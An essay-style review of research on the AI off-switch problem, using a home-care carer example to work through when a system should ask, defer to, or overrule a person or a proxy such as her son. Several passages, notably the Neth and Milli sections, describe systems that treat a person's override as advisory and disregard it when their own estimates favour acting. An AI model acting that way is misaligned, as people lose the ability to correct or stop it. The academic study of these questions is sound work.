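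In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how a penalty for communication affects the off-switch theorem. A system that is certain what a person wants will then never defer, even when the person is perfectly rational, whereas without the penalty deferring would be as good as its other options. They conclude that people who value their off switch should not penalise a system for sending messages. This is hard to follow literally because a badly timed message disturbs people, but the agency can at least ask early in the day and make it easy to reply.

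The same paper shows why the system has to keep track of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, four learning methods each estimated a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. The method that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The other three also recorded the uncertainty in their estimates, and they did defer. Their decisions were fairly similar even though their calculations differed in accuracy.

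A system can sometimes avoid asking by searching its records for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a system that can search, ask, or continue with other parts of its task, while the person it works for is only sometimes available. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. One failed search lowers that 60% to about 43%, so searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure.

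In this example the penalty is 0.1 for each search and 1 for each period of delay, and the person is available in half of all periods. If the penalty for interrupting her is 1.5 or less, the system should ask immediately and keep searching until she replies, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. If the penalty is 3, it should search once before asking, and if the penalty is 8, it should search three times. Other unfinished work can be a reason to ask sooner, because the system can do that work while it waits for the answer. The agency might ask the woman first, then check which carers are free while it waits for her reply.

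Wang and colleagues assume that a successful search finds the correct answer. This is reasonable for a delivery date in an old order but much less so for a person's wishes. A search of the woman's file would find her remark that she slept better when her sister stayed. That remark is evidence about the carer, but it doesn't settle the question.

When several questions compete for one person's attention, the burden of asking each one depends on the others. In another of the paper's examples, one question is urgent but the records will probably answer it, while a second is less urgent and the records probably won't answer it. If these are the only two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third that only she can answer, she should start with the second and leave the urgent one to a search of the records, which will probably make asking her unnecessary. An agency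 that also wants to ask about meals, medication and transport should therefore not set the burden of each question separately.

Experiments suggest that choosing questions by their value works better than asking as many as possible. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that simulates the answers a user might give and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them when given examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked, by about six percentage points.

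In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked very few clarifying questions when set to reason for longer, and often gave worse answers as a result. Both tests used simulated users, who don't get tired of questions or give up on a conversation, so the right number of questions for real people could be different.

### Where the theorem's premises fail

In the off-switch game, the claim that waiting is never worse than deciding without the person's answer depends on two assumptions: the system values what it would learn, and the answer reveals the person's true preference. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts both assumptions.

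A system values free information if it maximises expected value and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Some designers might prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such a system can rationally avoid information because it might be misled. Exact updating also requires too much computation in many realistic problems, so even a system that tries to do it may have to allow for its own mistakes. One reply is that designers shouldn't build systems that avoid information. Neth finds this reasonable but points out that many people are cautious about worst cases and may want a system that is too.

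Misleading answers are the more immediate problem for the agency. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so there is a 90% chance that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, because she accepts 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Because asking adds so little, booking without asking is better if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

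Neth also separates deferring from learning. A system that defers must do what the person says, while one that only learns from her answer can still choose for itself. In the carer case, suppose the system is 98% confident that the woman wants the carer, she errs 10% of the time, and she cancels. The chance that she wants the carer falls to about 84%, and at that probability sending the carer is still worth 3.8 on average. If her override is advisory, the system will send the carer despite her refusal. If it is binding, the system's estimates favour not asking her.

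Neth argues that the system is right to treat the woman's refusal as probably a mistake only if its starting probabilities are sound. Part of the game's appeal was that designers would not have to specify correctly what people want, because the system would always defer. Once answers can mislead, whether it defers depends on those starting probabilities, which may be just as hard to get right. This objection succeeds, because the overconfident system described above would have the same reason to disregard the woman even though its 98% estimate would be wrong.

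A surprising refusal is a good reason to ask again in different words. If the woman cancels a second time and her errors are independent, the chance that she wants the carer falls to about 38%, and the system's calculation then favours sending nobody. Her second answer is less informative if the same misunderstanding affects both answers. The decision about who sleeps in her house is hers, so the system should follow her refusal even when its calculation favours sending the carer.

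The theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files for a user. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

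| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code she is approving. On the old system, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new system, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Always asking is therefore not necessarily the best policy, even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her interests exactly.

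Giving people slightly more information doesn't reliably fix this. In a variant of the example, the assistant asks less often under the best plan once the user can see her full version number. However, Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. In the file example, telling the user the type of code and letting her decide would be worth 2, more than either of the other plans. The agency should likewise tell the woman who would come, at what time and at what price, because she would have to guess these details if asked only "Do you want a carer tonight?"

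Finally, she may be unable to rank the options. A carer might make her feel safer but reduce her privacy, and she may not know how much privacy she would give up to feel safer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so appear irrational to the system. The system would then record a higher error rate for her, which would weaken the case for asking her, although she has made no mistake. The agency can avoid this by letting her answer "I can't decide" and recording that answer as it stands.

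### Reversible steps, suggestions and silence

The off-switch game gives a system fewer options than it has in practice. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on home assistants that act without waiting for a request, proposes that such an assistant could also take a step that is easy to undo, make a suggestion, keep observing, or stay silent.

Acting first can be better than asking if the person can easily correct the result. When REVOIR was tested on ambiguous questions, some simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections, while the other methods tested all needed more. A wrong first answer to an ambiguous question about a film wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

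Sending a carer is harder to reverse. Suppose the agency sends one to the woman's door at nine in the evening, and she loses 3 if she turns an unwanted carer away, instead of 30 if the carer stays. If she always turns an unwanted carer away, this trial is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, which is better than asking beforehand if the burden of a question is more than 0.6. But many people find it hard to send away someone who has come to help. If she manages it only half the time, the trial is worth 4.7, and asking is better unless its burden is more than 3.3. An action counts as reversible here only if the person is likely to reverse it.

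A better first step would be to reserve the carer, with free cancellation until six, and ask the woman in the afternoon. This keeps the option open without changing anything in her life or sending a stranger to her home before she has agreed.

Actions that nobody can undo call for more caution. If the harm from an unwanted action were 300 instead of 30, a system with 98% confidence should ask as long as the person's error rate was below 38%, compared with 6% in the original example. Neth describes a system that is fairly sure people would accept a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. Even a small chance of being wrong about that justifies asking many questions.

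Suggestions suit cases in which acting unasked would be presumptuous but little is lost if the person ignores them. An and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that only suggests a lighting change the first time a situation arises, but adjusts the lights automatically once it has repeatedly seen what the person prefers in that situation. Continuing to observe is best when better evidence will soon arrive anyway, such as when a sensor is temporarily unreliable.

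An agency should not ask a person what they want when the answer is unlikely to change its decision. If there were only a 2% chance that the woman wanted a carer, even a perfect answer would be worth just 0.2, and the agency should leave her alone unless something changes.

The best option also depends on what the system's estimate is based on. If the 80% comes only from similar clients, a question about what she generally likes could settle the matter for months. If it comes from her accepting a carer on four nights out of five, An and colleagues would have the system accept that her choices vary and perhaps start with a reversible step, because more questions may never reveal a stable preference. But her choice may vary for reasons she knows on the day, such as how she slept the night before. Asking about tonight would then still be useful, even though asking what she usually wants would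 not.

A system that asks must also decide what to do if nobody answers. Suppose the woman replies correctly half the time and otherwise doesn't reply. Asking is then worth 4 on average if the system treats silence as a no, and 5 if it treats silence as a yes, because sending a carer is worth 2 when there is an 80% chance she wants one. If the accurate estimate is 68%, sending a carer loses 2.8 on average, so the system should treat silence as a no. The system could reasonably go by these averages when controlling a bedside lamp. But a missed message doesn't give an overnight carer permission to enter her home, so the agency should send nobody and try to reach her another way.

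## When the overrider speaks for someone else

Suppose the 84-year-old woman can no longer make this decision and her son can override the agency's system on her behalf. The system still estimates an 80% chance that she wants an overnight carer. It can still send one, drop the idea, or propose it and wait for an answer, but that answer will now come from her son, who won't have to live with the carer.

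The off-switch game doesn't cover this case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of a second human to future work, and in the later version by Garber and colleagues, the human and the assistant receive the same payoff. A son who pays the carer, or who would otherwise have to stay the night himself, has a different payoff from his mother's. The three-party calculation below adds him to the game and does not appear in either paper.

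### The three-party calculation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the value of waiting that works for any pattern of human decisions. Let U be what the action is worth to the affected person, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth the average of π(U) × U, because a blocked action is worth 0. In the original game, the person who decides is also the person affected. When the son decides for his mother, U is what the action is worth to her, and π(U) describes his decisions. His own gains and losses affect the value of waiting only if they change which proposals he allows.

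The carer has only two possible values, so the formula reduces to the same one as for the woman's own mistakes. If her son blocks a carer she wants at rate f and lets through one she doesn't want at rate m, waiting for him is worth

8 − 8f − 6m.

Her mistakes came from misreading a message or answering half asleep, but her son can read the message correctly and still go against her wishes.

One hypothetical son is attentive and tries to answer as his mother would, but often misjudges her (f = 0.30, m = 0.35). Another is exhausted, has been sleeping on her sofa, and wants a carer so that he can go home. He approves almost everything (f = 0.10, m = 0.90). The table compares them with two sons who always give the same answer.

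| Who answers | False-block rate (f) | Missed-block rate (m) | Accuracy | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive son | 30% | 35% | 69% | 3.5 |
| Exhausted son | 10% | 90% | 74% | 1.8 |
| Son who always agrees | 0% | 100% | 80% | 2 |
| Son who always cancels | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 |

Sending the carer without asking is worth 2. On these figures, waiting for the attentive son is better than that and waiting for the exhausted son is slightly worse, even though the exhausted son is right more often.

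The exhausted son scores well only because most women in this position want a carer and he nearly always says yes. He approves 90% of the carers his mother wants and 90% of those she doesn't, so the chance that she wants one is 80% whatever he says. Waiting for his answer therefore has the same effect as cancelling one carer in ten at random. The attentive son's yes raises the chance to 89%, and his no lowers it to 65%, which is below the 75% at which sending a carer breaks even.

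The value of waiting can be split into two parts to show this:

value of waiting = (share of proposals approved × average value of the action) + covariance of approval and value.

The covariance is positive if the proxy approves more often when the action is worth more to the affected person. The attentive son approves 63% of proposals, which gives 0.63 × 2 = 1.26, and the covariance adds 2.24, for a total of 3.5. The exhausted son approves 90%, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but his covariance is zero. A proxy with zero covariance can do no better than the system could alone.

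A proxy can be rational and still not be worth waiting for. A son who always agrees because he wants relief, or always cancels because he wants to save the fee, chooses perfectly by his own preferences, but his choice tells the system nothing about his mother's. A forgetful son who tries to follow her wishes is wrong 40% of the time, whether she would agree or cancel, yet waiting for him is worth 2.4. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system has reason to defer because it is uncertain about a person's preferences and assumes that the person is good at choosing by them, so a proxy has to be good at choosing by the preferences of the person he represents.

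### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

The agency can't measure these rates for the son, because his mother can no longer confirm what she wants. Researchers estimate such rates by asking people who still have capacity what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, then comparing their answers with their relatives' predictions.

The most commonly cited result is that relatives are right about what a patient would want 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the medical term for proxies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review of studies of patients with cognitive impairment or scenarios involving it, reports a similar median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

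A simple rule can predict a patient's treatment choices as accurately as a relative can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested the rule that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise nobody does. The rule matched patients' choices in 78.5% of cases, and relatives matched them in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the relatives did better than 68%. The rule uses no information about individual patients, but its equal accuracy doesn't mean that the relatives knew nothing more. They may have recognised some unusual wishes that the rule got wrong, and made mistakes in other cases where the rule was right.

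A stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how high overall accuracy can hide important errors. In the study, 200 pairs of patients and proxies considered hypothetical treatments. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the proxies were 96% accurate, but four of the five patients who would have refused the drug had proxies who accepted it. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, the proxies were 87% accurate, but 17 of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure had proxies who turned it down.

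These proxies failed to block the drug for 80% of the patients who would have wanted it blocked, and they blocked 89% of the procedures that patients would have wanted. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only five and 19 patients, respectively. The study's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.18 for the drug to −0.02 for joining one type of clinical trial. A system that waits for a relative mainly to catch unusual wishes should therefore not rely on relatives' high overall accuracy.

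Relatives' confidence is a limited guide to their accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss respondents believed about their partners' wishes with the partners' own answers. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation. Out of three questions, those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right than those who felt they knew them poorly. A relative's confidence should therefore carry only a little weight.

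How well people know a relative's wishes also depends on the type of decision. In the same study, 41.8% of respondents were wrong about how important it was to their partner to choose where to die, and 30.4% were wrong about the importance of not dying alone. Only 8.4% were wrong about life-prolonging treatment without hope of recovery, which almost everybody rejects. Having a stranger in the house at night seems closer to the first two, so the agency shouldn't assume that a son who knows his mother's views on life support also knows how she feels about this.

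It is less clear whether talking beforehand helps. The 2006 review found that earlier discussions of a patient's treatment preferences did not make relatives more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which such discussions were associated with much better predictions, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which relatives predicted better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Both studies are small, and pairs who discuss treatment may differ in other ways from pairs who don't. But a conversation takes little effort, and it may produce a specific statement that the system can record.

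The wording of the question may also matter. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which family members' predictions were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on patients' well-being than on their preferences. To learn what a mother would want, a system could ask her son "If your mother could decide, would she want a carer tonight?" instead of "Do you want us to send a carer?", which invites him to answer for himself.

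### When a proxy's own interests affect the answer

A proxy can intend to follow someone's wishes and still be influenced by his own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes at the end of life but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some inaccuracy comes from differences in how willing people are to take risks, rather than from misjudging what the partner wants. A cautious son might know that his mother would accept a small risk of falling at night and still be unable to accept it for her.

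Nicholas and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence in a much larger experiment, described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*. Nearly 6,000 people read about unconscious 85-year-old patients and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. Respondents who would want it themselves were more likely to recommend the treatment. Support was 39.8% for patients with normal cognition and 21.5% for those with dementia. Even when the patient had asked for treatment in an advance directive, support was 18.6 percentage points lower if she had dementia.

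The respondents were not deciding for their own relatives, and the descriptions omitted the chance of survival, so some may have assumed that the patients with dementia were less likely to recover. Still, the directive should have settled what the patient wanted. The researchers suggest choosing a surrogate who shares one's values, which is sensible because that surrogate's projections are more likely to be correct.

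A financial or practical interest can affect the answer in the same way, and the effect depends on which decision the interest favours. Suppose the attentive son usually follows his mother's wishes but decides by his own interest on a share q of occasions. If he wants relief, he approves the carer on those occasions, and waiting for him is worth 3.5 − 1.5q. This never falls below 2, the value of sending the carer without asking. If he wants to save the fee, he cancels instead, and waiting is worth 3.5(1 − q). Sending the carer without asking is then better once he follows his own interest more than about 43% of the time.

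An overrider's interest in approving the proposal looks harmless here only because the system's 80% estimate is correct. If the accurate figure were 68%, sending nobody would be the best choice without asking. Waiting for the attentive son would be worth 1.4, but waiting for the exhausted son would be worth −2.5. The exhausted son would approve most of the unwanted carers that an overconfident system proposed, and the agency would record a family member's agreement each time.

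The system should therefore record whether the proxy would gain or lose from the decision and whether that interest favours the answer he gave. A son who recommends the carer even though he pays for it gives stronger evidence than one who recommends it because he wants to go home. An interest does not prove bad faith, and disqualifying every relative who has one would leave many people with no proxy. The exhausted son may have a fair claim to rest, which is a reason to help him but not evidence of what his mother wants.

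Current language models do not clearly treat a caregiver's preference with more caution than a patient's. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests how often models change their advice when a user expresses a preference for inferior care. For most models, the shift toward the inferior option did not clearly differ between patients speaking for themselves and caregivers speaking for them. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which shifted more for patients. The other models may also treat the two groups differently, but by too little for the test to detect. A patient who understands the options may choose inferior care for herself, but the same preference from a caregiver is only evidence of what she would choose, so a system should ask what that evidence is based on.

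### When a predictor and a proxy disagree

A predictor trained on survey answers or on the person's own records can provide a second estimate of what the person wants. Suppose it predicts that the woman wants a carer, and the son says she doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the son and the predictor make independent errors, we can calculate which is more likely to be right from their accuracies alone.

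The calculation uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A relative who is right 68% of the time has odds of 0.68/0.32, or 2.13. The Swiss predictor described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* is right 70.6% of the time, which gives odds of 2.40. When the two disagree, the odds that the predictor is right are 2.40/2.13, or 1.13 to 1. That is a probability of 53%, only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor were right 82% of the time, the probability would be 68%.

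Agreement between the 70.6% predictor and the relative is more informative. With these accuracies and independent errors, they would agree in 57% of cases, and their shared answer would be right about 84% of the time. An agency could use the comparison to find the other 43%, which need a closer look.

The errors may well not be independent, since a relative and a predictor can both miss a wish that is unusual for someone of the patient's age. If the errors were independent, both would be right in 48% of cases. If both were instead right in 60%, they would be correct only about 74% of the time when they agreed, and the predictor would be right in 57% of disagreements instead of 53%. To know which figures apply, an agency needs data on the relative's and the predictor's answers for the same people.

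The calculation also assumes that each opinion is equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no, which is badly wrong for the exhausted son. He says yes equally often whatever his mother wants, so his answer shouldn't change the system's estimate, even though his overall accuracy is 74%. The system needs his separate approval rates for wanted and unwanted carers, which can't be worked out from a single accuracy figure.

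Relatives who are shown a prediction of a person's wishes may not use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor is right 80% of the time and relatives alone are right 60% of the time. If relatives who see the prediction are right 65% of the time, they gain only 5 of the 20 percentage points they would have gained by adopting every prediction.

Relatives could do better than the predictor if they overrode it mainly when they had information it didn't use. An agency that shows families predictions should therefore compare relatives' accuracy with and without the predictions, because the predictor's own accuracy doesn't show how good the final decisions will be.

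Researchers disagree about how accurate a predictor must be before it is used to challenge a relative. Earp and colleagues originally thought it need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whose criticism they quote, think it should demonstrably outperform relatives before it is used to question their judgements or resolve disputes between them. The 53% figure supports this stricter standard for settling disputes, since families should not lose a decision to a predictor so close to chance. The standard can be much lower when the predictor is used only to ask a relative to explain a disagreement, because the relative can answer and keep the decision.

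That explanation may be the most useful result of a disagreement. Earp and colleagues suggest that having to explain a departure from the prediction could lead relatives to notice that their own emotional needs, finances or preferences are influencing them. The explanation can also reveal facts the predictor lacked. If the son says that his mother sent a night nurse away after an operation at 79, the system should lower its estimate because of that incident, however accurate he generally is. If he can say only that carers are expensive, he has given the system no information about her.

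### Whether a less accurate proxy should still decide

Suppose a predictor eventually becomes clearly more accurate than most relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision someone makes for a patient or who makes it. The three-party calculation addresses only which decision is made. There are several reasons to let a less accurate proxy decide anyway, and some support his authority more strongly than others.

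The woman may have appointed her son herself. If so, that was a decision about her own life, and respecting it doesn't depend on how well he predicts her wishes. This matters because the 2006 review found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin. But many people never choose a proxy, and this argument doesn't support deferring to a relative whom the law selected by default. Some people who did choose may also have overestimated how well that person knew their wishes.

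People may also want a prediction used. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people who were asked to imagine losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% supported using a predictor as part of the decision process and 15.2% opposed it. This doesn't show that they would want it to replace a relative. Shalowitz and colleagues propose letting people state in an advance directive whether they want a chosen surrogate or a predictor to decide.

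Surrogates tend to see it differently. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard and colleagues) reports interviews with 26 people who had experience as surrogates. Although 21 supported using predictors, a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. If the son has authority because his mother chose him, this cannot be right, because her choice to have a prediction considered should bind him just as her choice of proxy binds everyone else.

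A relative can also give reasons. Critics argue that a predictor cannot understand why a person holds a preference, and that respecting the person requires this understanding. Earp and colleagues reply that it is still useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows exactly why. They add that a language model can point to relevant evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Relatives and doctors can then judge how much weight to give the email. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype that shows which values each recommendation is based on and points out tensions between those values.

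This reply works best when the reason is a document that others can check. A model's fluent explanation may have little to do with how it reached its prediction. Likewise, the exhausted son could sincerely say that his mother would like the company, even if exhaustion drove his decision. A proxy's ability to give reasons therefore supports their authority only if someone asks for those reasons and considers whether they concern the patient.

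Besides explaining his decision, the son can be held responsible for it. Others can question him, hold him to his duties and in serious cases replace him, whereas a predictor can't be held responsible. Earp and colleagues accept that human surrogates and medical staff should remain responsible for treatment decisions even when they use a predictor. Responsibility doesn't make the son more accurate, and it may make him too cautious if he fears blame for one kind of mistake more than another. It is still a good reason both to keep a person in charge and to record the prediction he saw and why he departed from it.

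The woman might prefer a son who sometimes gets it wrong to a program that usually gets it right, because she wants her family to look after her. The calculation can include that preference as one of her wishes. Waiting for the exhausted son is worth 1.8, compared with 2 for sending the carer without asking. The system should therefore wait if having her son decide is worth more than 0.2 to her, which is a fiftieth of what a wanted carer is worth. The same preference might not be enough where a wrong decision would do far more harm.

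The effect on families is harder to include. Shalowitz and colleagues note that making the decision might help relatives come to terms with what has happened or might be a burden, and the few studies available did not show which effect was larger. A prediction could relieve some of the pressure, but it could also add to it, because a relative who disagrees with a confident prediction may feel obliged to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that families who don't want this extra burden can choose not to see the prediction, unless the patient is known to have wanted it used.

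A son might decline to see a prediction of his mother's wishes because he finds it distressing, or because he doesn't want anyone to compare his answer with it. If he stands to gain from the decision, the agency should let him decline to read the prediction but keep it on file for anyone who later reviews his decision.

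## Learning from an override

When someone cancels tonight's carer, the override is also evidence about what the agency's system should propose to this woman in future, and perhaps to other clients. How much the system should learn from it depends on why the person cancelled, and a button press doesn't record the reason.

### What an override can mean

There are four common explanations for a cancelled carer, and each calls for a different change.

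| Explanation | What would point to it | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| The woman doesn't want a carer | She also turns down other nights and other carers | Its estimate of her wishes |
| The timing was bad | She cancels tonight but accepts tomorrow, or asks for an earlier hour | When it proposes a carer |
| The overrider misunderstood | They cancelled without opening the details, or change their mind after an explanation | How it words the proposal |
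| The overrider has other aims | Her son cancels whatever she has said, and he pays the fee | Its record of how he decides |

People also override because of problems that have built up. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The arm's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made less progress over the preceding steps. The researchers had told participants to step in when the arm was failing or progressing too slowly, so the result partly reflects those instructions.

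A larger study let 120 people take hold of a robot arm whenever they liked. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed their 3,585 corrections and found that a model using seven features of the arm's motion predicted them better than one using only the motion's efficiency. The paper also cites earlier work in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. If the agency's carers arrived late on three nights and the woman cancels the fourth visit, she may be objecting to the lateness, and a system that looks only at tonight's proposal would miss that.

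The alternative a person chooses in an override is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, 30.1% of takeovers moved the robot arm further from its goal, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) therefore treats a correction as evidence that the person prefers the new behaviour to the one it replaced, though they may like something else better. If the woman swaps the overnight carer for an evening visit, the system has learned that she prefers the visit to the carer, but she might prefer her sister to both.

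### What to record

To tell the explanations apart, the system should record who overrode it and in what role, exactly what it had proposed, and which details that person saw. It should also record what happened over the previous days, what the person chose instead, and what happened afterwards. In Wang and Fitzgerald's tests on 876 corrections, comparing the new movement with the one it replaced was especially good for inferring a person's goal, and the moments before the correction helped predict when people would step in.

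The purpose of the override matters too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot washing a cup. An operator may take over to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup or to finish the washing, and each teaches the robot something different. Snatching the cup away shows that something was about to go wrong, but it doesn't demonstrate how to wash a cup. Similarly, if a case worker cancels a carer because of a complaint against him, the system should not conclude that the woman prefers to be alone.

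*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording separately whether a human took control, supplied a correction, audited a result or approved a change. Otherwise, the same intervention can count as a safety measure, training data and evidence of the machine's autonomy.

The person who overrides a decision can often say why. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) suggests letting employees leave comments on why they intervened. For the woman, four buttons labelled "not tonight", "not this carer", "no carers at all" and "something else" would be easier than writing a comment. Cancelling should work even if she presses none of them, because someone who has to justify a refusal may give up and accept.

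### Updating on one override

Suppose overriders block 90% of unwanted carers and 20% of wanted ones, and the system starts from a 20% chance that the woman doesn't want a carer. The starting odds that the carer is unwanted are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An override is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the carer is unwanted, so it raises the odds to 1.125, a probability of 53%. A second override multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 5.06, a probability of about 84%.

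The second override is much weaker evidence if the same misunderstanding could have caused both. Suppose someone who has mistakenly cancelled once has an 80% chance of doing so again. The second override then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, and the probability rises from 53% to 56%.

Allowing a proposal is also evidence. On the same figures, overriders allow 10% of unwanted carers and 80% of wanted ones, so approval lowers the chance that the carer is unwanted from 20% to 3%. This applies only if the overrider saw the proposal. A system that counts every unread message as approval will soon be almost certain, without evidence, that the carer is wanted.

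A good record makes each override more informative. Suppose that people block 20% of wanted carers: 10% because of bad timing, 6% through misunderstanding and 4% because the overrider has other aims. Suppose also that people block unwanted carers only because they are unwanted. If the record rules out misunderstanding and other aims, the override multiplies the odds that the carer is unwanted by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the probability rises from 20% to 69% instead of 53%.

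The starting estimate matters just as much. If the system starts with a 10% chance that the carer is unwanted, one override raises that chance to only 33%. Suppose a wanted carer were worth +10 and an unwanted one −10. Sending the carer despite the override would then be worth about +3.3 on average (6.7 − 3.3), so a system that treated overrides as advisory would do it. With the actual stakes of +10 and −30, sending the carer is worth about −3.3 on average, so even that system would not.

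### When inference beats obedience

A system that ignores an override in the equal-stakes case is not malfunctioning. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a system can serve a person better than one that always obeys her, if its model of her is right.

In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides each time whether to obey. Each action has measurable features, such as cost or hours of company, and its value to the human is the sum of these features, each weighted by how much she cares about it. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, which aren't always the best ones for her. As before, β measures how noisy her choices are, and she orders an action worth Q with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). If β is 2 and one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other,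 she orders the better one 73% of the time.

In the simplified version that the paper analyses, inference is at least as good as obedience on average. Each decision is independent of the next, so the robot does best by taking the action with the highest expected value given all the orders so far, and following the latest order is always one of its options. Inference is strictly better if the human ever errs. If she never does, her order is the best action under every set of weights consistent with her orders, so the two policies are identical.

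Milli and colleagues simulated a human with a β of 2 choosing among 10 actions with 10 features. The robot earned more reward than an obedient one would have, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible as it learned. Its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for her. A human whose orders were noisier eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted.

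All of this depends on the model being right. In the equal-stakes example, if the correct starting figure were 20% rather than 10%, going ahead after the override would lose 0.6 on average instead of gaining 3.3.

### When the model leaves something out

The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot whose list lacked things the human cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

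The home-care case suggests why. Suppose the only feature in the system's model is hours of company, and the woman can have no visit, a one-hour visit or an eight-hour overnight carer. She orders the one-hour visit. If she likes company, eight hours would be better, and if she dislikes it, no visit would be, so the system treats her order as a mistake and overrules it. If the model also includes the feature "a stranger in the house overnight", the order makes sense, because she may like company but dislike having strangers there while she sleeps. A system with extra features has more ways to make sense of her requests, so it is less likely than one with missing features to mistake a sensible request for an error.

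Milli and colleagues use this to test for missing features. Their test uses a robot that picks whichever weights make the human's orders most likely, with a large cap on their size. After a single order, the robot will follow that order if any weights would make it the best action. It should therefore follow nearly every first order, unless people often give orders that no weights could justify.

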